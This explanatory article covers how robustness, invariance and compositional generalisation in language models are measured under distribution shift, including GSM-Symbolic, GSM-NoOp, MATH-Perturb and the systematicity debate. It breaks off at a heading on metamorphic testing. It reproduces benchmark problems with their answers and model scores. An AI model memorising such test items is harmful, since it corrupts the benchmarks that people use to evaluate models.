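# Measuring robustness, compositionality and invariance in neural reasoning under distribution shift

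## Robustness, invariance and compositionality defined

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples. It adjusts a large set of internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples, rather than following rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers usually score a network on new problems that resemble those examples. A network can score well whether it has learned a method or a set of habits that happen to work on familiar material. Robustness, invariance and compositionality help distinguish the two, because each concerns what happens to the answers when the problems change.

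Most current work concerns language models, and nearly all of these use an architecture called the transformer. A transformer handles text as a sequence of short pieces, called tokens, and a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on information from others. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, typically by making it predict the next token. They may then fine-tune it, or train it further on a narrower set of examples. A user can also put a few worked examples in the input without changing the model's weights, a practice called in-context learning. When given a problem, the model often writes intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before its answer.

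### Training data and test data

The training distribution is the source of the training examples, including how often each kind appears. The test distribution is the source of the test problems. A test is in-distribution when the two match and out-of-distribution when they differ, and the difference is called a distribution shift. For example, training a network to add two-digit numbers and then testing it on four-digit numbers introduces a distribution shift. Researchers often create a small shift on purpose by editing a test problem, and this edit is called a perturbation.

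All of this assumes the tester knows what was in the training data. Contamination, the presence of test problems or close copies of them in that data, breaks the assumption. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a less obvious form, combination leakage. A researcher who trains a network from scratch can withhold certain combinations of parts and be sure they are new to it, but a pretrained model may already have been trained on them. Its success on "new" combinations is therefore weaker evidence of compositionality than the same success from a network with a known training set. Leakage weakens the evidence from failures less, because it would normally help the model succeed.

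### Robustness, invariance and equivariance

Write x for a problem, f(x) for the model's answer, and Tx for the problem after a change T. A model is robust to T if its accuracy holds up on the changed problems. It is invariant to T if

f(Tx) = f(x),

that is, if it gives the same answer before and after. Robustness is about being right and invariance about staying the same, and the two can diverge even in one set of results. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems, and also 80 of the 100 altered versions, but fails on a different 20 each time. Its accuracy has not moved, yet 40 of its answers have gone from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

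Whether an answer should stay the same when the input changes depends on the task. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) therefore defines an invariance mapping as a change to the input that would leave an ideal model's output unchanged. Examples are turning an active sentence into the passive and rotating a photograph by 90 degrees. Neither change preserves the right answer in every task. Rotation, for instance, matters when a program has to tell a 6 from a 9.

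Exact equality is also a strict requirement for a language model, which outputs probabilities over possible continuations. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) therefore uses approximate invariance, where ε_T measures how sensitive the model is to a change T that should not matter.

Some changes should alter the answer, and in a predictable way. The model is equivariant if

f(Tx) = T′f(x),

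where T′ is the change to the answer that corresponds to the change T in the problem. Invariance is the special case in which T′ does nothing. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Worlds*, use equivariance to check whether a language model takes its answers from the documents in front of it. They replace the people, places and organisations in a question and its documents with invented ones, each original getting one substitute. They then translate the model's new answer back and compare it with the old one. Suppose a passage names a company's chief executive, and the tester changes that name to Elian Voss throughout. A model that relies on the passage should now answer "Elian Voss". A model that relies on memory may repeat the real name, and by the standard of invariance it would pass. Equivariance catches it. Still, equivariance does not guarantee a correct answer either: a program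 that always copies the first name in the passage follows every substitution perfectly.

### One problem under five changes

An example problem is "Mia has 4 boxes of 6 pencils. She gives away 5 pencils. How many pencils does she have left?" The answer is 4 × 6 − 5 = 19.

| Change | What the altered problem contains | Right answer | Property tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| New name | Omar in place of Mia | 19, as before | Invariance |
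| New numbers | 8 boxes of 6 pencils, 10 given away | 38 | Equivariance |
| Irrelevant sentence | An added "Each pencil is 7 inches long." | 19, as before | Invariance |
| Second problem | A shop sharpens each remaining pencil for 3 cents; what does Mia pay? | 57 cents | Compositional generalisation |
| More steps | After giving away 5, Mia buys 2 more boxes, loses 3 pencils and buys 1 more box | 34 | Length generalisation |

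Robustness applies to every row, because in each case a tester can ask whether accuracy survives the change.

Whether the renaming in the first row tests invariance or equivariance depends on what the question asks for. If the question were "Who has pencils left?", the answer should change from Mia to Omar, so the renaming would test equivariance. Nguyen and colleagues allow for this with back-translation that converts names but leaves answers such as numbers unchanged.

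The new numbers in the table are convenient because doubling both the boxes and the pencils given away doubles the answer, whatever the starting values, so T′ is "double it". Most changes to the numbers have no such rule. A problem with 3 boxes of 8 pencils and 5 given away also has the answer 19. If both problems have 7 boxes instead, the answers become 37 and 51. The old answer therefore does not determine the new one, and the tester has to compute the new answer from the problem's underlying formula. Equivariance in a looser sense covers this case too, because the answer still changes in the way the new numbers require.

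The last two rows test compositional and length generalisation only if the training data meets certain conditions. Compositional generalisation means handling new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. Length generalisation means succeeding on inputs that are longer, or need more steps, than any in training. If the training set contained many five-step pencil stories, the final row is an ordinary in-distribution test.

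### What makes a function compositional

Xu and colleagues define a compositional function as one of the form

f(x) = g(φ₁(c₁), ..., φ_K(c_K)).

The input x consists of K components with values c₁ to c_K. Each component has its own function, φ₁ to φ_K, which computes an intermediate result from that component's value alone. The function g combines these results into the output. In the sharpening problem, c₁ is the story about Mia's pencils, which φ₁ turns into 19, and c₂ is the price sentence, which φ₂ turns into 3 cents per pencil. The function g multiplies the two results.

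The definition follows *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023), which illustrates it with pictures of two simple shapes called sprites. In this example, c₁ lists the first sprite's position, shape, size and colour, φ₁ draws that sprite on its own canvas, φ₂ draws the second sprite on another, and g lays one canvas over the other. Wiedemer and colleagues trained an ordinary network on pictures in which one sprite kept a fixed base form while the other varied, so training covered every sprite but only a small fraction of the possible pairs. They measured the fit by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The network scored 0.948 on pictures of the kind it had trained on, but −0.500 over all pairs. A network with the overlaying step built in scored 0.951 over all pairs. These results suggest that training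 on compositional data does not by itself make a network generalize to new combinations.

In a fair test of compositional generalisation, every value of every component appears somewhere in training, but the tested combinations do not. If a value is missing from training, Wiedemer and colleagues class the problem as interpolation or extrapolation. Length generalisation also falls outside this definition, because training fixes the number of components at K and a longer problem has more.

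The formula alone also places very little constraint on f, since any function fits it if g is f itself and each φ returns its component unchanged. Calling a function "compositional" is informative only if the pieces are restricted, for instance by requiring that g be simple and that the φs perform most of the computation.

### How the properties come apart

A program that answers "19" to everything is perfectly invariant, since f(Tx) = f(x) for every T, but it is useless. An invariance score is therefore meaningful only alongside an accuracy score. A program that adds up every number in a story combines parts consistently, but an irrelevant "7 inches" makes its answer wrong.

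Correct answers to combined problems do not show that a system uses the parts. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, where a and b are things and R is a relation between them. The simplest way to store it is probably a list of four unanalysed items. A speaker with that list makes no mistakes, though nothing in the list records that the a in one sentence is the same as the a in another. If a third thing, c, is added to the language, the list has no entry for aRc.

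### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The lookup table illustrates a dispute that began in 1988, when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn criticised connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks. They observed that anyone who knows English and understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". They called this property systematicity, meaning that the ability to understand one arrangement of parts goes with the ability to understand the others. A person who had learned English from a phrase book would lack it, because one can memorise any line without learning the rest.

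Their second step concerned explanation. In a classical symbolic system, the representation of "John loves Mary" contains separate symbols for John, Mary and loving, arranged in a structure. A system that can build it already has everything it needs to represent "Mary loves John". A neural network that can represent one sentence may be unable to represent the other. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin added in 1990, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that one can train a network to recognise both sentences or only one of them. On this view, any systematicity in a network is a lucky accident. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks could at best describe how a brain implements a symbolic system.

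The complaint was that network theories do not explain why all human minds are systematic, not that networks cannot behave systematically. As Goodale and Mascarenhas stress, a network that can implement a symbolic system can also produce systematic behaviour.

Critics replied that symbolic theories do not explain systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) retells an example by the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa. A machine assembles sentences from the symbols John, Mary, Jane and loves, but its program allows "John loves Mary" and forbids "Mary loves John". The machine builds wholes from meaningful parts but is not systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that somebody has to add the prohibition, whereas a symbolic system is systematic by default. That defence has some force, but it replaces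 the claim that symbolic systems must be systematic with the claim that symbolic theories need fewer extra assumptions. David Chalmers objected that the original argument proves too much, because it would count against every neural network, including the brain and any network that implements a symbolic system.

Eponon and colleagues apply Aizawa's point to transformers and conclude that these models fail on new combinations because of their architecture. That conclusion is premature, because a network whose architecture permits systematic behaviour without requiring it may still learn it from data, and only tests can show whether it has. Researchers still disagree about the results. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that networks still lack human-like systematicity, and Goodale and Mascarenhas reject a prominent claim that meta-learning, or training across many small tasks, had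 met the challenge.

### Hadley's three levels

Testing requires deciding how new a sentence has to be. *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning* (Hadley, 1992) provides a scale of novelty based on the positions each word occupied in training.

- **Weak systematicity.** The sentence is new, but training showed every word in every position it can take. After "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", the network handles "Mary loves John".
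- **Quasi-systematicity.** The network also handles new sentences with another sentence inside them, provided that each embedded word held the same position in some simple training sentence. It copes with "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom" after training on "Jane saw Tom".
- **Strong systematicity.** The network handles words in positions they never held in training. Hadley's model here is a child at the zoo who has only heard "look at the otter" and "this is an otter", and who soon says "this otter is chasing the other one".

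Some impressive scores mean less when judged on this scale. Hadley applied it to a network by Mark St. John and James McClelland that assigned roles, such as who acted and who was acted upon, to the words of simple sentences. The network trained on 1,750 of the language's 2,000 possible sentences and got 97% of the other 250 right. But the 250 were apparently chosen at random, and each noun filled a given position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. Training could have missed a noun in some position only if all 200 of those sentences were among the 250 used for testing. The test therefore almost certainly measured weak systematicity.

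Hadley and Hayward (1995), in *Strong Semantic Systematicity from Unsupervised Connectionist Learning*, set a stricter standard, requiring the network to assign the right meaning to new sentences, both simple and embedded. They built a network that met it. Eight of its twelve nouns appeared in training only as subject or only as object, and it interpreted thousands of sentences that used them in the opposite role. Its design included built-in slots for agent, action and patient, so the result is better evidence of what a network can do with the right structure than of what learning alone provides. They did not present it as a refutation of Fodor and Pylyshyn.

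People outside the developer usually cannot tell which positions a word held in a pretrained language model's training data. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) suggests that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to networks that researchers train themselves.

### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

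Hadley's levels describe behaviour, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn were writing about representations, the internal states that stand for John, Mary and loving. Vegner and colleagues argue that much later work conflates the two. A network is behaviourally systematic if it gives a pattern of right answers across related inputs, and representationally systematic if it encodes each input's parts and their arrangement in a regular way.

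Passing a test is poor evidence about a network's representations when the test has a shortcut. Psychologists once took success at matching pairs of shapes as proof that an animal grasped "same" and "different", until experiments found that some animals were responding to how varied the display was. SCAN, a widely used test built from artificial commands, has faced a similar objection. If a network cannot pass a test without systematicity, success is stronger evidence, and Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer systematic representations from it. That inference rests on their theory, so someone who doubts the theory will want to look inside the network. Failure is also ambiguous, because the network may lack the representations or may have them and be unable to use them.

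Vegner and colleagues cite a case of the second kind. Seijin Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on a task that required it to recombine hidden variables. They could decode those variables from its internal activity, yet the transformer failed on new combinations. It succeeded only after they added a second network that took the variables explicitly as input. Information can be present in a network without affecting its answers, so evidence about representations has to include interventions that change the internal state and test whether the answer changes too.

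Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, collected both kinds of evidence from two fairly small language models, GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B. For the behavioural evidence, they gave each model ten worked examples and asked it to find either the negating word in a new sentence or the stretch of the sentence that the word negates. On the first task, the models scored 62.0% and 64.3%, no better than a simple baseline at 64.7%. On the second, the score depended on the form of the reply. Qwen3-4B scored 76.0% when asked to copy out the negated stretch, 32.6% when asked for only its last word, and zero when asked to mark each token with a 0 or a 1. The sentences and the relation being tested were the same each time, so this is also a failure of robustness.

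To test the models' representations, they kept only the items that a model had answered correctly when given examples. They extracted from its activity a vector, or list of numbers, meant to summarise the task, and inserted it into the model while it processed a sentence without examples. When the task was to find the negating word, this restored up to about 90% of the correct answers in GPT-J-6B and 80% in Qwen3-4B. When the task was to find the negated stretch of the sentence, it restored between 0% and 50%. The models may have no stable representation of what a negation covers, or a single vector may be poorly suited to a task whose answer is several words long. The second possibility is probably not the full explanation, because the vector also had little effect in GPT-J-6B when the answer was only the last word.

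## Changing the numbers or adding irrelevant facts in maths problems

GSM8K is a public set of more than 8,000 grade-school maths word problems that need only basic arithmetic. Developers have long used its 1,319 test problems to compare language models. Contamination may have inflated the results, and a score on one fixed set does not show whether a model could solve the same problems with different numbers. To address both weaknesses, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, generated thousands of new versions. Most models scored lower on them, and the study concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning formally. Two re-evaluations in 2026 have weakened the evidence for that conclusion.

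### From a problem to a template

In one GSM8K problem, Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total number of toys to 62, so the tube held 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14 balls. Mirzadeh and colleagues turn a problem like this into a template as follows.

1. They replace the details with variables: a name, a family member, the three toy counts x, y and z, and the total.
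2. They give each variable a set of allowed values. The family member can be a nephew, cousin or brother. The toy counts run from 5 to 99, the total from 100 to 499 and the answer from 85 to 199.
3. They state the conditions that the values must meet, here x + y + z + answer = total. Other templates require one number to divide another, so that the answer is whole.
4. They rewrite the worked solution with the same variables, so that a program can compute the right answer for every version.
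5. They review ten generated samples per template by hand, and look again at any question that fewer than two models answer correctly.

The published ranges exclude the original problem. Its total of 62 is below the minimum of 100, and its answer of 14 is below the minimum of 85. Mirzadeh and colleagues report checking that the original values satisfy all conditions, but these values satisfy the sum and not the ranges. The template was meant to change which numbers appear, but it also gives every variant of Sophie's problem an answer at least six times as large as the original.

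The full benchmark has 100 templates with 50 variants each, or 5,000 questions. The questions are in 50 sets, each with one variant of every template. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Each model received eight worked examples and wrote a chain of thought before its answer.

### Results for models from 2024

The table gives accuracy in per cent for seven of the 25 models. The last column comes from a companion test, GSM-NoOp, which adds an irrelevant clause to each problem.

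| Model | 100 original problems | Variants | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 10.1 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Several small models scored between 5 and 12 points lower when names and numbers were changed, while GPT-4o's score barely changed and o1-mini's rose. Changing the numbers had a larger effect than changing the names. Gemma2-9B-it scored 88.6% when only the names changed, 83.1% when only the numbers changed and 79.1% when both did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation, since having the original problems in the training data would mainly raise scores on those problems.

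Scores also varied from set to set, although every set required the same reasoning steps. Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. This spread shows inconsistency, because a model that always or never solved a given template would get the same score on every set. But it is not a weakness beyond imperfect accuracy, because chance alone would produce at least as much variation. A model with a 79% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly would produce scores with a standard deviation of about 4 points, compared with 3.0 for Gemma2-9B-it.

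Another experiment added clauses that affect the answer. One problem is to find the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 after that. A harder version adds a second price cut after 25 minutes, and a still harder one adds a 25% discount on bills above $10. Over these three levels of difficulty, Gemma2-9B-it's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 68.1% and then 41.8%. o1-preview, also from 2024, showed no such decline, scoring 92.7%, 95.4% and 94.0%.

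### Testing whether the drops exceed chance

Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test to compare the 50 set scores with the score on the original problems. This test treats the original score as exact, although it comes from only 100 questions. For Gemma2-9B-it, the original score of 87 out of 100 has a standard error of about 3.4 points, while the average over the 50 sets has a standard error of only about 0.4 points. The test uses only the smaller error, which makes the gap of 7.9 points look overwhelming. By the same test, o1-mini's rise from 93.0% to 94.5% is highly significant, although contamination would cause a fall.

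Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and analysed the results with a method that accounts for similarities among variants of the same problem. The 50 variants of Sophie's problem share a story and a sequence of steps, so a model that fails one will probably fail many of the others. Treating them as independent evidence overstates how much the results show about problems in general.

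Their method, a generalised linear mixed model, has the compact form

Correct ~ Variant + (1|Id).

Written out, with p as the probability of a correct answer, it is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × Variant + u_Id.

Variant is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a generated one. The term u_Id gives each template its own baseline difficulty, which separates the difficulty of the story from the effect of new numbers. The coefficient b is the change in the log-odds of a correct answer from originals to variants. To see how far b could vary by chance, Długosz and colleagues resampled the 100 templates 2,000 times, keeping each template's questions together, and refitted the model each time.

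Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. After a correction for running 20 tests, only phi-2, a small Microsoft model, still showed a significant change. Its score fell from 60.0% to 39.7%.

This does not show that the other drops were zero. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points, and 100 original problems are too few to detect a drop of that size reliably. The 19 drops are also not independent evidence, because all the models answered the same questions. If the variants happened to be harder, all the models would tend to score lower.

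### Larger numbers as an explanation

Długosz and colleagues found a reason why the variants might be harder. They measured the digit load of a question as

γ = Σ log₁₀(n),

summed over the whole numbers that appear as digits in its text. Each additional digit adds about 1. For Sophie's original problem, the numbers 31, 8, 9 and 62 give 1.49 + 0.90 + 0.95 + 1.79, or about 5.1. The template also permits 84, 57, 93 and a total of 331, with the answer 97. That variant has a load of about 8.2. Some permitted variants have a lighter load than the original, but the ranges make this uncommon.

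Across all templates, the variants contain systematically larger numbers than the originals. The share of numbers at or below a given size differs by up to 12 percentage points between the two collections. When Długosz and colleagues added digit load to their statistical model, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant in four of the eight affected models.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this possibility and rejected it. They acknowledged that the variants have more three-digit answers, but found that models such as Gemma2-9B-it add and subtract numbers of that size almost perfectly. In its written solutions, 98.9% of the calculations were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. Over four calculations, however, those rates would give 95.7% and 93.4% correct answers, assuming that any error makes the final answer wrong. By this rough estimate, arithmetic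 accounts for about 2 points of Gemma2-9B-it's 7.9-point drop.

The reason for the drop seems to differ between models. Długosz and colleagues asked the eight affected models to write a short Python program for each problem, so that the computer did the arithmetic. With the simpler of two program formats, phi-2 scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants, so its 20-point drop disappeared. This suggests that phi-2 could often set up the solution but not do the arithmetic. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B showed a significant drop only with the standard GSM8K prompt, and digit load did not explain it. For these two models, Długosz and colleagues saw no better explanation than patterns learned from training data.

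One wrong answer they reproduce shows how hard it can be to separate the causes of errors. In a variant of Sophie's problem, Valeria has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals and 30 rings, and ends up with 238 toys. Mistral-7B-Instruct made an arithmetic mistake when it added the first three numbers and got 158 instead of 148. It then made a different kind of mistake by subtracting 238 from 158 rather than the reverse, got −80 and declared the problem faulty.

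The re-evaluation is limited to models with at most 27 billion parameters, none newer than those in the original study. Some of its scores also differed from the earlier ones by more than 20 points, perhaps because the available versions of the models had changed.

### Automatic number changes in newer models

Writing templates by hand is slow. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, automated most of the process with a language model and kept the numbers small. Their system writes a problem's solution as a formula and checks that the original numbers give the original answer. It then chooses new numbers, recomputes the answer from the formula and edits the text to match. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so the answer is 48 + 48/2 = 72. The new version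 has 30 friends and "a fifth as many", so the answer is 30 + 30/5 = 36.

Barker and colleagues generated new versions only of problems that the open model GPT-OSS (120B) had already solved. On 732 altered GSM8K problems, GPT-OSS scored 87.8%, DeepSeek-R1 (70B) 80.6% and Gemma4 (31B) 74.2%. The researchers report these scores as drops of 12.2, 19.4 and 25.8 points from a starting accuracy of 100%.

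The 100% starting point is misleading for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma4, because only GPT-OSS had solved all the source problems. On the full set of 2,000 original problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.0% and Gemma4 81.4%. Their real drops are therefore probably much smaller, although the source problems may have been easier than average for them too. GPT-OSS might not have scored 100% again even on the unchanged problems, since a model can fail a problem it has solved before. Running them a second time would have shown how much of its 12-point drop came from the new numbers.

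Some of the errors may also come from the test. Gemma4 scored 81.4% on the original problems, below the 85.3% that Mirzadeh and colleagues recorded on GSM8K's test set for Gemma2-9B, a much smaller and older model. This suggests a problem with the evaluation, and Barker and colleagues acknowledge that long answers may have been cut off or misread. Automatic checks can also miss faulty rewrites, and the system kept only 39% of the GSM8K problems it tried to alter. On MAWPS and MultiArith, two sets of shorter, more regular problems, it kept more than 93%, and all three models scored between 96.6% and 100%.

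Small changes have also had uneven effects outside word problems. The Ramanujan Machine project built ASyMOB, a set of 17,092 problems in symbolic mathematics such as integrals and limits. Some variants change a number, and others insert an expression equal to 1, which leaves the answer unchanged. Success rates fell by up to 70% on some kinds of change, but those of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most advanced models tested, fell far less.

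### Irrelevant clauses

The largest drops in the Apple study came from GSM-NoOp, whose name refers to a computer instruction that does nothing. Its added clauses resemble the pencil length in Mia's problem, but they sound more relevant. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

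Accuracy on problems with an irrelevant clause was lower than on the GSM8K test set by 17.5 points for o1-preview, 32 for GPT-4o and 65.7 for Phi-3-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause, but this did not reliably help. Phi-3-medium rose only from 29.4% to 30.2% and Llama3-8B-Instruct from 18.6% to 19.6%, while the much weaker Gemma-2B rose from 4.7% to 48.3% and Mistral-7B from 16.2% to 62.5%. Perhaps the weaker models copied the steps in the examples, which were also correct for the new problem, while the stronger ones tried to use the extra information. If so, a model can score higher on this test by reading the problem less carefully.

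The main objection is that people usually mention a fact because it matters, so a solver who leaves out the small kiwis may be making a reasonable guess about what the questioner wants. A replication in March 2026 tested this with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses, of which 945 were usable. With all of these included, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. With only the clauses that GPT-5.5 judged truly irrelevant, the drops were between 0 and 2 points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

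The result makes ambiguity a serious but unproven explanation for the original drops. A language model wrote the clauses, and they may differ from Apple's. The filter kept only 117 of the 945 questions, or 12%. With so few questions and an accuracy near 95%, the margin of error is about ±4 points, small enough to rule out a 30-point drop but not a small one. A second auditor, Claude Opus, kept 36%. The two agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The drops were indistinguishable from zero under either auditor, so the finding does not depend on which was right.

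Another problem is that both auditors were language models. If they call a clause ambiguous for the same reasons that it misleads other models, the filter removes the cases the test is meant to find. Some of the filter's decisions are also debatable. The filter removed a clause about last month's sale price because a solver might use either price, but kept one about unpaid days off in an earlier month. Human auditors who did not know how the models had answered would be a better check.

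Ambiguity also explains the errors in some of Apple's published examples better than in others. In one example, Liam buys school supplies at current prices, and the question asks what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which is difficult to defend as a sensible reading of the question.

### Changes that demand a different method

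Changing the numbers or adding irrelevant clauses doesn't change the method needed to solve a problem, so a model that has memorised the method can pass these tests even if it would also use the method where it doesn't apply. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests for this weakness using MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems. Twelve PhD students edited 279 of the hardest problems, changing as little text as possible, to produce simple variants that the original method can still solve and hard variants that it cannot.

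In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three are picked at random. The task is to find the probability that the three sit next to each other. There are 120 possible groups and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three people give presentations in a specific order. The first must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. The three must still be consecutive, but the second presenter must also be in the middle, which happens in a third of those cases, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts. In 30% of its failures, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

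| Model | Original (%) | Simple variants (%) | Hard variants (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

All 18 models in the study did worse on the hard variants. The drop alone is weak evidence of memorisation, because the variants require more difficult methods and even a model that had memorised nothing would lose accuracy. The kinds of mistake are more informative. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors by hand and attributed 40% of o1-mini's to memorisation, with an estimate of 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One original problem asks for all integers that satisfy an equation. Its variant changes the equation and asks only for the smallest solution, which is 10. In a quarter of its attempts, o1-mini found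 the right solutions but listed them all, as the original problem required.

Huang and colleagues also showed models the original problem and its solution before asking them to solve the variant. This helped nearly all of the models on the simple variants. On the hard ones, it corrected many errors but introduced others, because models followed a method that no longer worked. Most models gained less than 5 points overall.

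The simple variants remain useful for detecting contamination. MetaMath-13B solved 32.3% of the original problems from MATH's training set but only 5.2% of those from its test set. On simple variants of the same problems, it scored 7.3% and 7.8% respectively. Its advantage on the training problems disappeared when the details changed, as would be expected if it had memorised the answers.

Since then, the original problems have become too easy to distinguish between the best models. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Pro's 96.4% as the top score as of January 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. These scores don't show how well such models would do on hard variants, since o1-mini also scored above 94% on the originals but dropped 16 points on the hard variants.

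Changing a rule that problems normally take for granted can also make a familiar procedure fail. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) includes addition in unfamiliar number bases. In base 9, digits carry at nine instead of ten, so 5 + 8 is 14 (one nine and four units). In base 11, 59 + 37 is 95, but a model that adds in base 10 will answer 96. To check that a model understands the altered rule, the test also has it count, for instance by naming the number after 11A in base 11, which is 120 (A stands for ten).

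Without this check, a wrong sum might just mean that the model had misunderstood the instruction. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) summarises the results as showing that models did consistently and substantially worse under altered rules even though they understood them. The models of 2023 therefore relied partly on practice with the usual rule. This doesn't show that they had only memorised sums, because a solver with a general procedure can still carry it out less reliably in an unfamiliar base.

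### From accuracy drops to claims about reasoning

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as the use of logical steps to reach a novel goal. From the drops in accuracy, they infer that language models instead match new problems to similar ones from training. This inference holds only if a system that reasons would be equally accurate whatever numbers or extra clauses a problem contains. People do not meet that standard. A pupil who understands addition will make more mistakes with 84 + 57 + 93 than with 31 + 8 + 9, but we would not conclude from this that the pupil cannot reason.

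The standard also gives contradictory verdicts when applied consistently. GPT-4o lost 0.1 points when the names and numbers changed and 32 when irrelevant clauses were added, so it would count as reasoning on one test but not on the other. Stable accuracy is inconclusive too, as o1-mini's results on the simple and hard variants of MATH show. It is more useful to ask which features of a problem affect a given model's accuracy, and why. The causes of error in this section include arithmetic slips, memorised answers, misapplied methods and ambiguous wording, which need different remedies. Długosz and colleagues are right that a single verdict on all language models hides these causes.

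A different kind of evidence also counts against the general claim that language models cannot reason. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). Both proofs come with computer-checkable versions. No training set contained a solution, because none existed. By Mirzadeh and colleagues' own definition, this is reasoning towards a novel goal, even if the individual steps resemble earlier mathematics.

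Such proofs are weak evidence of consistency on easy problems, because a system needs to find a proof only once. If a proof checker rejects 49 failed attempts, a correct fiftieth still settles the problem. On GSM-Symbolic, every failure lowers the score, and usually no checker screens the model's answers. A system that gets one grade-school problem in 50 wrong might be able to prove a famous theorem and still be a poor choice for unsupervised bookkeeping.

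OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 illustrates both the strength and the unreliability of neural reasoning in mathematics. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 of them, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Although this is an extraordinary result for research mathematics, the success rate was about 9%. The company withdrew the three preprints because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that grade-school tests are designed to catch.

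Unreliability has also limited models on problems of intermediate difficulty. When GPT-5 was among the newest models, the research group Epoch AI compared results from mathematics competitions on a common difficulty scale. Public models solved more than 95% of problems rated up to 5, and GPT-5 solved more than 67% of those rated 6 to 7. Epoch AI attributed the remaining gap to unreliability. A single accuracy figure cannot measure this directly, because a model that solves every problem on two attempts out of three gets the same average as one that always solves two thirds of the problems and never solves the rest. Researchers can distinguish these cases by testing models repeatedly on the same problem and on altered versions of it.

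## Rewording or re-encoding a problem without changing its meaning

Rewording a problem doesn't change its answer, so the tester doesn't have to work out a new one, as they usually would after changing the numbers. If a model answers the two versions differently, at least one answer is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know which. Software engineers call this kind of comparison metamorphic testing. T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed it in 1998 for programs whose correct output is hard to establish. It suits language models because labeling millions of test inputs by hand is impractical.

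### How metamorphic testing works

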